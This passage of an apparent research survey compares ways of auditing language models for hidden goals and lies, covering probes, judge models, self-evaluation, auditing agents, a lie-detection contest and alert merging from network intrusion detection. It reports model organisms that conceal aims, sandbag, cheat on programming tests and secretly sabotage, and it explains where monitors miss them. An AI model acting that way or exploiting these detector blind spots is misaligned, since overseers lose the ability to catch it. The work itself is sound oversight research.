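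There are two plausible explanations. KTO may change the activations so that they contain less readable information about the behaviour. Alternatively, the tools may distract the investigator agent. The agent had to stop investigating after writing 25,000 tokens, so working on uninformative readouts left it less room to question the target. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar distraction with transcripts from Petri, the automated tester. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. The benchmark scores only the agent's final guesses, so it shows that activation tools became less useful on these targets but doesn't show whether the activations contained less information.

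*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also points to training as a common cause of failure, noting that how interpretable a model organism is depends strongly on how it was trained. A model that deliberately conceals its aims could also mislead several methods at once.

Test sets may understate this problem. To show that an organism is lying, researchers must establish what it believes, which requires a method that can detect the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that this favours cases that are easier to detect, and that making an organism readable by one method may make it more readable by others. Their own filter, which relied on the written reasoning, has this effect, and Hollinsworth and colleagues applied a similar one. Cases that every method misses are therefore the least likely to appear in the data.

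### Judges that know the same things as the target

Prefilling, readouts and self-report all produce text, and a language model often judges that text. If the same model judges all three, a blind spot in it can affect all three results. Using a different judge for each method helps less than one might expect, because language models are trained on much of the same data.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, demonstrated this overlap in August 2026 after taking part in a lie-detection competition. The group asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, several hundred trivia questions five times each. It kept 60 questions that the model answered correctly all five times and 60 that it got wrong all five times, and paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest, so nobody could tell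 from its text alone whether it was a lie.

Three judge models still separated the lies from the honest replies, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. Whether a judge could itself answer the question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. When the researchers compared only questions a judge could answer, or only questions it could not, the judges' ability to separate lies from honest replies was indistinguishable from chance. On the trivia set, when one model did not know an answer, the other also failed about 96% of the time, compared with a baseline failure rate of roughly 23%. If both models had that baseline rate, their failures would have a correlation of about 0.95.

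This overlap lets a judge catch a model that pretends not to know a common fact. But the judge may be of little help when the target learned its secret in its own fine-tuning, and it may accept a falsehood that both models believe. Reading activations can sometimes reveal what the judge misses. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test on political topics, a judge model developed in China did not flag the target's falsehoods, but their probes usually did.

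The same pattern appears in large studies of language models, on questions other than trivia that a model claims not to know. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

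A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges grade open-ended answers without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

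Studies from 2026 suggest that newer models have not escaped the problem:

- In the panel of nine judges tested by Kohli, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they had access to the correct answers.
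- Hossain and colleagues tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.
- *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check product labels for online shops, found that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

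The studies disagree about how much changing the supplier helps. In *SynthAVE*, a new model family added more than a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on one set of questions, where the errors of leading models had a correlation of 0.42 across suppliers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a smaller open one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were much less accurate. All these figures come from quiz questions, labels and ratings of answers. They are a reason not to count a second judge as independent, but they don't measure the correlation between two judges reading an audit transcript.

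### Shared questions and training data

Methods that look different can rely on the same prompt wording. In the comparison of eight organisms, all three detectors relied on the same added question, "Did you respond truthfully?" If a model interprets that question in an unusual way, all three scores can be wrong together.

The wording of a probe's follow-up question matters more on some models than on others. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes to look for sabotage by AI agents, changing the follow-up question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on three versions of their follow-up question. The median balanced accuracy hardly changed, at 0.82 for "did you lie" and 0.79 for the versions about honesty and truthfulness, but on DeepSeek-V3.2 balanced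 accuracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. An auditor can check for this sensitivity by repeating the test with different wording.

Auditing methods can also share training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to distinguish factual statements made under an instruction to be honest from the same statements made under an instruction to be deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts, and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. The result was almost the same on Llama 3.3 70B. Two probes trained with the same instructions at different layers therefore probably have similar weaknesses, although the study didn't measure how much their errors overlap.

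The test cases also overlap. Cooney and colleagues adapted four of their seven behaviours from AuditBench, and Hollinsworth and colleagues reused all seven. If one of these behaviours is unusually easy to detect, or if models tend not to believe they have it, the published results for several methods will be misleading in the same direction.

### Failures that do not overlap

The first table also contains evidence that the oracle and the probe don't share a single weakness, because each catches some lies that the other is likely to miss. The oracle caught 88–92% of the lies told by the gender organisms, while the probe caught 25–48%. On the organism that praises Anthropic researchers, the probe caught 42% of the lies and the oracle caught 13%.

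The same organism can also be harder in one test than in another. When Hollinsworth and colleagues left the written reasoning in the transcripts and used answers to control questions as the clean cases, their probe's AUROC on the gender organisms rose from about 0.82 to 0.95. These organisms had been among the hardest for the probe and became the easiest group.

Cooney and colleagues found a sharper contrast in ordinary models that had been told to lie. On four models that do not write out their reasoning (Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models), their language-model judge had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52–0.60, while the two probes and the detector based on unrelated questions scored 0.70–0.84. The two probes resembled each other more, with a correlation of about 0.64 between their balanced accuracies across 32 models.

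Methods can also perform equally poorly for different reasons. As described earlier, fine-tuning seems to have weakened Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe, while their probe on the answer and their detector based on unrelated questions apparently never worked on lies about the user's gender. Retraining a probe to cope with fine-tuned models might fix the first problem without fixing the second.

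EleutherAI ran five linear probes on 28 deception datasets and found that every probe was significantly inverted on at least one of them, giving lies lower scores than honest answers. Each probe also worked very well on another dataset. In the study by Natarajan and colleagues, a standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, on a dataset in which models lie under pressure about facts they know. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697 on the same data.

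Over ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689, the best single replacement 0.721, and the best-matched probe for each dataset 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each match after seeing the results. Still, it suggests that probes for different kinds of deception have different weaknesses. An inverted probe is especially risky in a combined score because a rule that always gives it a positive weight will offset correct evidence from other methods. EleutherAI's final detector used only one linear probe, and only in cases that met two conditions.

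AuditBench reports a similar pattern for investigation tools. With ordinary chat, the agent of Sheshadri and colleagues identified targets that defer to users' mistakes in 17 of 64 runs, and targets that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64. With Petri's transcripts added, it identified the first in 41 runs and the second in 37. Suppose an auditor faces one of these two behaviours with equal probability, and runs are independent for each behaviour. Two chat runs would both miss it 27% of the time. A chat run and a Petri run would both miss it about 15% of the time, which is barely better than two Petri runs. The paper singled out these two behaviours because they differ so much, so the benefit of mixing tools is probably smaller across all 14 behaviours.

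### The missing correlations

No published study reports how the results of probes, prefilling, activation readouts and trained self-report correlate among bad models or among clean ones. These correlations would show how often the methods miss the same bad models and how often they raise false alarms on the same clean models.

Existing experiments could supply some of the figures. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored the same answers with three detectors, so their data should be enough to calculate how the detectors' scores correlate within each class of answers, though their paper doesn't report this. AuditBench's results could show which tools miss the same bad models, but they can't show whether tools share false alarms because the benchmark has no clean targets.

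Measuring correlations between verdicts on whole models would require many more models. With 56 bad models, a measured correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.75. Shared false alarms are harder to measure because they are rarer. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.3 between the probe and the self-report made them five times as common. Among 100 clean models, that would raise the expected number of double flags only from 0.5 to 2.5, a difference too small to establish reliably.

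## Does combining methods beat the best single method?

Combinations have sometimes beaten their best single method, usually by a small margin, but several have done worse. Nobody has merged probes, prefilling, activation readouts and trained self-report into one verdict. Researchers have tested a few signals at a time, either merging the scores with a fixed formula or having a person or language model weigh the evidence.

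Combining methods helps an auditor if the combination beats the single method they would otherwise have used. Beating the average performance of the combined methods is much easier. Researchers also have to choose the single method before they see the test results, because the top score among 20 methods on one dataset is partly due to luck.

### A judge combined with a self-evaluation

In July 2026, teams competed to build lie detectors in a contest called Aletheia's Quest. According to the organisers' announcement (Cadenza Labs, *Aletheia's Quest*, 2026), nine independent teams would prepare the datasets, and the ranking would depend on average AUROC across test sets the entrants had not seen.

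EleutherAI entered both of the contest's tracks. In the black-box track, detectors could use the transcripts, the suspect model's answers to questions, and a small judge model. In the white-box track, they could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities.

The team's black-box entry broke the judge's work into steps. The judge first answered the user's question from its own knowledge, without seeing the suspect's reply. Next, it rewrote the suspect's reply as a plain list of factual claims. It then chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the options in opposite orders to cancel any preference for one position.

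The white-box entry kept this judge and added a self-evaluation. The team showed the suspect model its own conversation as a transcript to audit, asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and measured how strongly the model preferred "No" to "Yes". The judge and the self-evaluation had equal weight. A linear probe also contributed in a few cases. These are the AUROCs on the contest's two validation datasets, Iris and Notus:

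| Dataset and suspect model | Judge alone | Judge, self-evaluation and occasional probe |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, Nemotron | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Iris, Qwen | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| Iris, Gemma | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Notus, Nemotron | 0.923 | 0.905 |
| Notus, Qwen | 0.872 | 0.932 |
| Notus, Gemma | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| Mean | 0.926 | 0.945 |

The combination beat the judge in five of the six cases and did worse in one. The largest gain was on Qwen, which fits the team's observation that Qwen judged its own conversations well while Gemma and Nemotron did not. The published results include no separate score for self-evaluation, so they don't show whether the combination also beat it on Qwen.

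An increase in AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945 is more useful than it looks. If the scores for lies and honest replies followed bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies would catch about 47% of lies instead of 39%. Under the same assumption, the increase would equal the gain from adding a correctly weighted, independent signal with an AUROC of about 0.75.

Improving the judge helped much more than adding signals to it. The organisers' baseline judge had a mean AUROC of 0.758, and the step-by-step procedure raised this by 0.168, almost nine times the gain from adding the self-evaluation and probe. The strength of the judge model matters too. In the first week, another team's black-box entry reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and beat every white-box entry submitted by then. The organisers later disqualified it for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed.

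### Why the team restricted its probe

EleutherAI counted the probe's score only if the transcript included tool use and the judge had found no factual claims to check. The team built a separate probe for each model family by telling models to lie, then taking the difference between their average activations when they lied and when they stayed honest despite the instruction.

The team had trained more than ten such probes during the contest. They often worked well on the development data, then performed at chance or became inverted on the leaderboard's data. The two conditions limited the probe to transcripts where the judge had little evidence, so an inverted score would cancel less correct evidence. They also prevented the probe from correcting the judge's mistakes on ordinary factual claims.

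The team chose these conditions by hand. It suggests that a language-model judge might instead learn when a particular internal signal is informative.

### The winning entries

The team SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI on the last day, with a validation AUROC of roughly 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track. The team used a fine-tuned model, extensive prompting and a single pass through each transcript. Its black-box entry roughly matched EleutherAI's combined white-box entry without access to the suspect model's activations.

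All these figures are probably optimistic because teams could submit a new version every half hour and see how it scored on the validation data. EleutherAI noticed that two versions could score within a few thousandths of each other on the leaderboard yet behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception, so it tested its later versions on 28 other sets of examples.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, describe the final white-box results on the hidden test sets. The winning detector scored the suspect model's judgement of its transcript. The top entry had a mean AUROC of 0.868 on the eight of ten test sets that the researchers could examine. The drop from 0.97 does not measure overfitting, because the test sets contained different kinds of lies.

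In these results, picking the best white-box detector for each of the eight test sets would have given a mean of 0.901, only 0.033 above the top detector alone. On transcripts from Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which players deceive each other, the best detector scored just 0.610, and more than 2.5% of randomly chosen directions in the activations scored higher. Choosing between detectors would not have helped much on this dataset, since all of them failed.

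### When adding two scores makes things worse

Al Zami and colleagues also tested a simpler combination that adds two scores computed from the same activations. For the "persona" score, they had models play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the average activations. For the "knowledge" score, they wrote the same denial, such as "I do not know the answer", after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer. The difference between those activations gives a direction for denying something the model knows.

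This test averages two standardised scores. Each score was divided by its standard deviation on ordinary replies, and the two were added with equal weights fixed in advance. The table shows the results on Liars' Bench, a public set of lies and honest replies.

| Model | AUROC: persona | AUROC: knowledge | AUROC: sum | Lies caught: persona | Lies caught: knowledge | Lies caught: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
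| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.906 | 47% | 21% | 38% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 14% | 21% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.900 | 0.515 | 0.847 | 43% | 7% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.533 | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The last three columns use thresholds that flag 1% of honest replies. The sum has a clearly higher AUROC than both of its parts only on Mistral, where the parts are about equally good. On Gemma, the knowledge score is barely better than guessing, and giving it half the weight lowers the AUROC from 0.900 to 0.847.

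On Llama, the sum and the persona score have similar AUROCs, and the difference of 0.007 is within the margin of error. But at the strict threshold, the sum catches 38% of lies, compared with 47% for the persona score, so an auditor who looked only at AUROC would miss this gap.

The researchers repeated the test on the eight contest datasets, where the persona score had a mean AUROC of 0.705 and the sum only 0.657. Two datasets account for the whole loss. On one, the knowledge score's AUROC was 0.206, and adding it to the persona score lowered the AUROC from 0.604 to 0.189. On the other, the persona score's AUROC was 0.683 and the sum's was 0.408. On the remaining six datasets, the sum did better, with a mean of 0.777 against 0.725. Nobody could have known beforehand on which two datasets the sum would do worse. EleutherAI's two conditions were meant to limit this problem.

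A standard probe trained on labelled examples beat both, with a mean of 0.784. It would have placed fifth among the contest's 30 published entries, while the sum would have placed sixteenth.

Combining methods can still protect an auditor from choosing a bad one. When Al Zami and colleagues averaged a detector's scores over 16 layers of Llama, the average did better than a layer picked at random, but for every detector built without labels, it did worse than the middle layer, which they had chosen in advance. Averaging methods may therefore help an auditor who doesn't know which one works, but it may reduce accuracy if there is good reason to trust a particular method.

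Combining methods is more promising when labelled examples of the right kind are available. One Liars' Bench dataset consists of replies about whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama, a probe trained on that dataset had an AUROC of 0.949. Adding a persona score built from characters who deny what they know raised the AUROC to 0.978 and helped at all 16 layers.

### Matching the probe to the type of deception

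An auditor could choose the probe that suits the case instead of merging several. Natarajan and colleagues tested this in February 2026. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and partial truth, and trained a probe on each pair. They also trained probes on control instructions and on many rewordings of the general instruction to be honest or dishonest.

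The averages given earlier amount to a gain in AUROC of 0.032 for the best single probe, which the researchers chose on a small validation set, and 0.108 for the best match on each dataset with hindsight. The gain from matching varied widely:

| Dataset | Standard probe | Best-matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in a game where the model must convince others | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
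| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately poor performance (sandbagging) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Some of the 0.108 gain is luck, because the best of more than 20 probes would show an improvement even if none of them suited the dataset. But the matches often make sense. For example, instructions about concealment worked well for sandbagging. In further experiments on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the type of deception beforehand, matched probes often beat the standard one.

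The activations contain enough information. Probes trained directly on each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The difficulty is that an auditor searching for an unknown behaviour usually doesn't know which direction to look in.

Running all 16 probes and flagging a reply if any of them fires would avoid having to choose one probe, but it would create more false alarms. If each probe independently flagged 1% of honest replies, about 15% of honest replies would be flagged at least once. To bring that back to 1%, the auditor would have to set each probe to flag only 0.06% of honest replies, and each would then miss more lies. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of specialised probes may work better than a universal one, but their gain of 0.108 comes from choosing probes, so it doesn't measure how well an ensemble would do.

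### Giving a text judge the probe's scores

A language model can also combine the evidence. Parrack and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, compared a monitor that reads only the transcript with one that also sees a probe's scores for the transcript's tokens. The difference in their performance measures how much the probe adds to the evidence in the transcript. They found a weak benefit from adding the probe's scores.

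This approach can handle false alarms better than a fixed formula. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Parrack's team confirmed that these probes often give high scores to innocent text such as fiction or role-play. A monitor that reads the transcript can disregard a high score when the user asked for a story, whereas a weighted sum would count it in full. But the monitor may also disregard a correct score because the text looks harmless, which is when an auditor most needs the probe.

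### Human teams

The clearest success for combining methods by judgement is the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 on the chocolate model, which had a hidden aim of pleasing its graders. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden aim. Between them, those three used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

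The game shows that people can work out the answer by combining several kinds of clue. A strange recipe is weak evidence by itself, but a feature or a training document about flaws in reward models could explain both the recipe and other odd habits. A fixed rule that adds up scores cannot make this connection, because no single method's score records the shared motive.

The auditing game is weaker evidence about which methods to combine. The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the unsuccessful team could only send it prompts. The training data alone might have been enough, since it included documents describing the graders' supposed errors. With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, and all four attempts were on the same model. The game also included no clean model, so it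 could not measure how often a team with many clues would make a convincing but false case against one.

### Auditing agents and pooled runs

Human teams are hard to test repeatedly because they can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic replaced them with investigator agents. An agent working alone found the chocolate model's hidden objective in 13% of runs. The researchers then added a second agent that read the findings of many parallel investigations and drew its own conclusion, which raised the success rate to 42%.

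This gain is much larger than that of any numerical combination. Pooling works well here because each run explores only a few of the possible explanations. If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. The actual gain can be much smaller, because runs by the same agent are likely to miss the same things, and the second agent still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

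In AuditBench, the benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours, pooling uncovered a behaviour nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of investigations for behaviours other than the intended ones. The scan showed that some models, after finishing their answers, went on to write the user's next message. A more specific check flagged this in 20.3% of a sample of transcripts, and 2,235 of the 2,240 flagged cases came from models trained with KTO, the method that penalises confessions.

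The researchers traced the fault to the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. The scan had also reported other unintended behaviours, but these appeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 new samples. Pooling runs produced good leads, but the researchers had to test each one again to separate the real fault from the rest.

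### Why useful tools may not help an agent

An investigator agent can have good evidence and still fail, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They tested tools outside an investigation in two ways. In one test, a model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge that already knew the behaviour decided whether individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests did not always improve the agent's results.

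Agents often underuse good tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they could ask the target to continue raw text, they never did. When a second model writes many prompts for this tool, it reliably reveals some behaviours in targets trained on documents, but agents using the plain version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Their weak choice of prefilled openings, described earlier, is another example.

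A noisy tool can distract an agent from a better line of inquiry. Agents that read summaries from Petri, the automated tester, asked fewer questions of their own. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, which agents without Petri almost never raised. The false admissions under honesty steering distracted agents in a similar way. On targets trained on documents and then given supervised training against confession, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

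Even relevant evidence may not lead agents to the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the specific tests. Sparse autoencoders found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed towards this behaviour. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but did not check for cheating on tests. Another target becomes steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for flattery of the user.

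The programming case also shows that a judge that knows the answer can make a tool look better than it is, because recognising that a feature fits a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour.

An agent does best when it can get a hypothesis from one source and test it with another. In successful investigations of the target that opposes AI regulation, features related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific policies. The target's answers revealed that it was sceptical of AI regulation but not of regulation in other areas.

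AuditBench does not show whether a full set of tools would beat the best single tool, because each configuration adds only one tool to ordinary chat. An agent with every tool might find more leads and check them in more ways, but it might also devote its limited investigation to the noisiest tool. The agent in these tests was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use tools well.

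### Does white-box evidence add anything?

Outside auditors often lack the access needed to read a model's activations, so it matters whether activations add anything to a good investigation based on text. Researchers have reached different answers, partly because they tested different kinds of lies and different text judges.

The strongest results for text come from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings in which openly available models lied, for instance about known facts, their own abilities or the reasons for an answer. The large model Qwen3-235B detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when simply asked about them. Models detected lies better when the question attributed the conversation to another AI than when it asked "Did you lie?", which supports the design of EleutherAI's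 self-evaluation.

Such scores leave little room for a probe to add anything, but they require a capable judge. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models were close to chance. Fine-tuning Gemma raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in its training data but only to 0.70–0.75 on other types. A text detector can therefore have the same weakness as a probe, learning the surface features of familiar lies.

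The test may also favour methods that read text. In some settings, the transcript included instructions telling the model to lie, so a judge that saw them could easily detect the lie. The researchers also used another language model, GPT-5, to review the labels, and about a quarter of them changed. Where GPT-5 and the judge apply the same criteria for what counts as a lie, the judge's score will look better than it should.

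Hollinsworth and colleagues found a small advantage for probes in a more realistic setting, where an AI agent secretly pursues a second task while working on the one it was given. On two sets of such tasks, their best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The monitors received the agent's actions but not its written reasoning, and having the reasoning might have helped them. A comparison on the largest Qwen model left out commercial monitors such as Opus 5.5 because they blocked too many requests.

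The probes' larger advantage was that they were orders of magnitude cheaper to run than the text monitors they beat. That could justify using a probe even if it added no accuracy. These scores don't show whether a probe and a text monitor would do better together, because the two might catch and miss the same sabotage.

In AuditBench, by contrast, the investigator agent did best with black-box tools. But the agent also had more control over the best of these, which accepted a hint from it and tried up to 100 new prompts based on that hint. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools returned results from 50 fixed prompts, and the agent could not change the prompts or ask the oracle its own question. The comparison therefore partly measures the benefit of being able to follow up a suspicion.

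The contest's white-box track also included methods that did not read the suspect model's activations. EleutherAI's self-evaluation needed only the probabilities of two possible answers, which some companies could provide without giving access to activations. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* read the activations of the contest's judge model rather than the suspect's. A lead for the white-box track therefore does not show that the suspect's activations contained anything the text lacked.

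The case for white-box evidence is strongest when a lie and an honest reply use the same words, as when two models deny having a hidden goal and only one of them has it. Even then, researchers need to check what the detector is measuring, because Cooney and colleagues' doubts about model organisms' beliefs make both its successes and its failures hard to interpret.

Al Zami and colleagues partly control for this problem by running a model organism's transcripts through the original model, which never had the hidden behaviour, and applying the same detector to its activations. If the detector still separates lies from honest replies, the evidence must be in the text.

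One test of this used a version of Llama trained to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. The knowledge score had an AUROC of 0.861 on the trained model's activations and 0.629 on the original model's, so the trained model's activations added something. But the result is fragile. The best 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.824 on the same transcripts, and the knowledge score's AUROC was only 0.440 on a Mistral model trained to keep the same secret.

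## How does network intrusion detection merge alerts from many sensors?

AI auditors have run only a few experiments on merging evidence. Computer security teams have dealt with a similar problem for more than 20 years and have a routine for it. Their basic tool is the intrusion detection system, which monitors a network or a single computer and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack.

*A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity* (Asad, Adhikari and Gashi, 2023) describes two main types of intrusion detection system. Signature-based systems compare traffic with a database of known attack patterns and blacklisted addresses. Anomaly-based systems use models trained on past traffic and flag whatever looks unusual.

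Sites run several intrusion detection systems because each covers something the others don't. A sensor on the network can detect an outsider who tries one machine after another. A sensor on a single machine can identify the program under attack but usually has no information about other machines. Signature-based systems also miss attacks that nobody has written a signature for. Wide coverage produces many alerts, often thousands a day according to Julisch (2001), *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency*.

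### From 200 alerts to one report

Suppose a company's sensors produce these alerts in 15 minutes. The alerts are invented, and they simplify a simulated attack that Valdes and Skinner used to test their merging software in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation* (2001).

| Sensor | What it reports | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Network sensor | Scan of the web and mail servers from outside address A | 1 |
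| Sensor on the web server | Scan from A | 1 |
| Sensor on the mail server | Scan from A | 1 |
| Commercial network sensor | File uploads from an employee's computer | 190 |
| Sensor on the mail server | Break-in from A | 4 |
| Commercial network sensor | Break-in at the mail server from A | 2 |
| Sensor on the payroll server | Break-in from the mail server | 1 |

The most serious alert is the last one, and an analyst reading the raw list could easily miss it among the uploads.

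The software first converts all 200 alerts to a common format, with fields for the source, the targets, the type of attack, the time and the sensor. Sensors often use different names for the same attack. In Valdes and Skinner's test, one sensor recognised a specific scanning tool while another reported only a general "portsweep", so they compared broad classes of attack instead of exact names.

Next, the software removes duplicates by grouping alerts from one sensor about the same activity into a thread, even if they are far apart in time. The 190 uploads become one thread, and the whole stream shrinks to seven threads.

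The software then compares threads from different sensors. For each field j that two alerts have in common, Valdes and Skinner compute a similarity Sⱼ between 0 and 1. They also set an expectation Eⱼ, which is how strongly they would expect that field to match if the alerts were related. The overall similarity is a weighted average:

similarity = Σ EⱼSⱼ / Σ Eⱼ

The two threads about the break-in at the mail server match in source, target and time, but one sensor classifies the attack as a "privilege violation" and the other as "user subversion". Valdes and Skinner's table, which they filled in by judgement, gives these classes a similarity of 0.6. If the expectations are 0.9 for source and target and 0.6 for class and time, the overall similarity is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.36 + 0.6) / 3.0 = 0.92. With a threshold of 0.6, the software merges the threads.

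A weighted average alone can merge alerts that should stay separate. If the second break-in had come from an unrelated address, the source similarity would be 0 and the total 0.62, still above the threshold. Valdes and Skinner therefore also set minimum similarities for particular fields, and the software does not merge alerts that fall below any of these minimums, whatever the total. The settings depend on the attack. For example, the software gives little weight to a matching source in attacks that use forged source addresses.

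In the example, the three scan reports become one incident and the two break-in reports at the mail server become another. The uploads and the break-in at the payroll server are separate incidents, so four remain.

Some alerts may come from stages of a single attack. *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation Based on Prerequisites and Consequences* (Cui, 2002) describes a way to link them that Cui developed with Peng Ning and Douglas Reeves. Each type of alert has prerequisites, which must be true for the attack to succeed, and consequences, which may be true if it does. The software links two alerts when a consequence of the earlier one matches a prerequisite of the later one.

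An attacker can learn from a scan that the mail server runs a vulnerable program, which is a prerequisite for breaking into it. Controlling the mail server is in turn a prerequisite for attacking the payroll server from there. The three incidents become one attack with three stages, leaving two items on the analyst's list.

The remaining alerts are for uploads that company policy allows. Merging has reduced these alerts to one line, but they will return tomorrow. Julisch argues that operators should find and remove the root causes of such alerts. Julisch's clustering method replaces specific details with broader ones, such as an exact address with "any office computer", until many alerts fit one description. An analyst then interprets the description. The company could change the sensor's rule to ignore permitted uploads, but a rule that ignored all uploads would also hide a malicious one.

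*Clustering intrusion detection alarms to support root cause analysis* (Julisch, 2003) reports that a few root causes account for about 90% of alarms. *Intrusion detection alarms reduction using root cause analysis and clustering* (Al-Mamory and Zhang) reports that most causes of false alarms are not attacks, and that removing these causes improves the quality of later alarms.

### What merging achieved

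Valdes and Skinner's simulated attack produced more than 1,000 alerts in about 15 minutes, most of them from permitted uploads. Grouping them into threads left about 60. On three weeks of real traffic, the software reduced 4,439 alerts to 604, a cut of 86%, although the paper's summary puts the reduction at one-half to two-thirds.

Merging alerts also revealed an easily missed pattern. Over six days, ten small scans, each of a few connection attempts, came from two similar addresses. Together the scans covered 11 machines, which made them much easier to recognise as a slow, deliberate search.

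These numbers measure how much shorter the list became, not whether the groups were correct. Software that merged every alert into one would shorten it even more.

Cui came closer to measuring accuracy by testing the conjecture that linked alerts are more likely to be true than isolated ones, since false alarms should rarely form a plausible sequence. In experiments, the share of false alerts fell significantly when Cui considered only linked alerts. However, an analyst who keeps only linked alerts could discard a true one because the sensors missed the other stages of the attack.

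Other work merges detectors' verdicts on the same event. *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Gu, Cárdenas and Lee, 2008) applies the joint likelihood ratio rule described earlier. Three yes/no detectors can give eight combinations of results, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which combinations raise an alarm. Ranking the combinations by likelihood ratio reduces the choice to at most nine rules, one for each possible cutoff in the ranking.

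The test used 30 minutes of web traffic from Georgia Tech, about five million packets. Half of it served as training data, and the other half contained injected attacks at a rate of 0.082%. Of the three detectors, Snort matches known signatures, while PAYL and NetAD learn which byte values normally occur in traffic.

An alert from PAYL alone deserved higher priority than a joint alert from Snort and NetAD. A majority vote would ignore the PAYL alert and accept the joint one. Gu and colleagues found that their method outperformed majority voting, weighted voting, and the "any" and "all" rules across several datasets.

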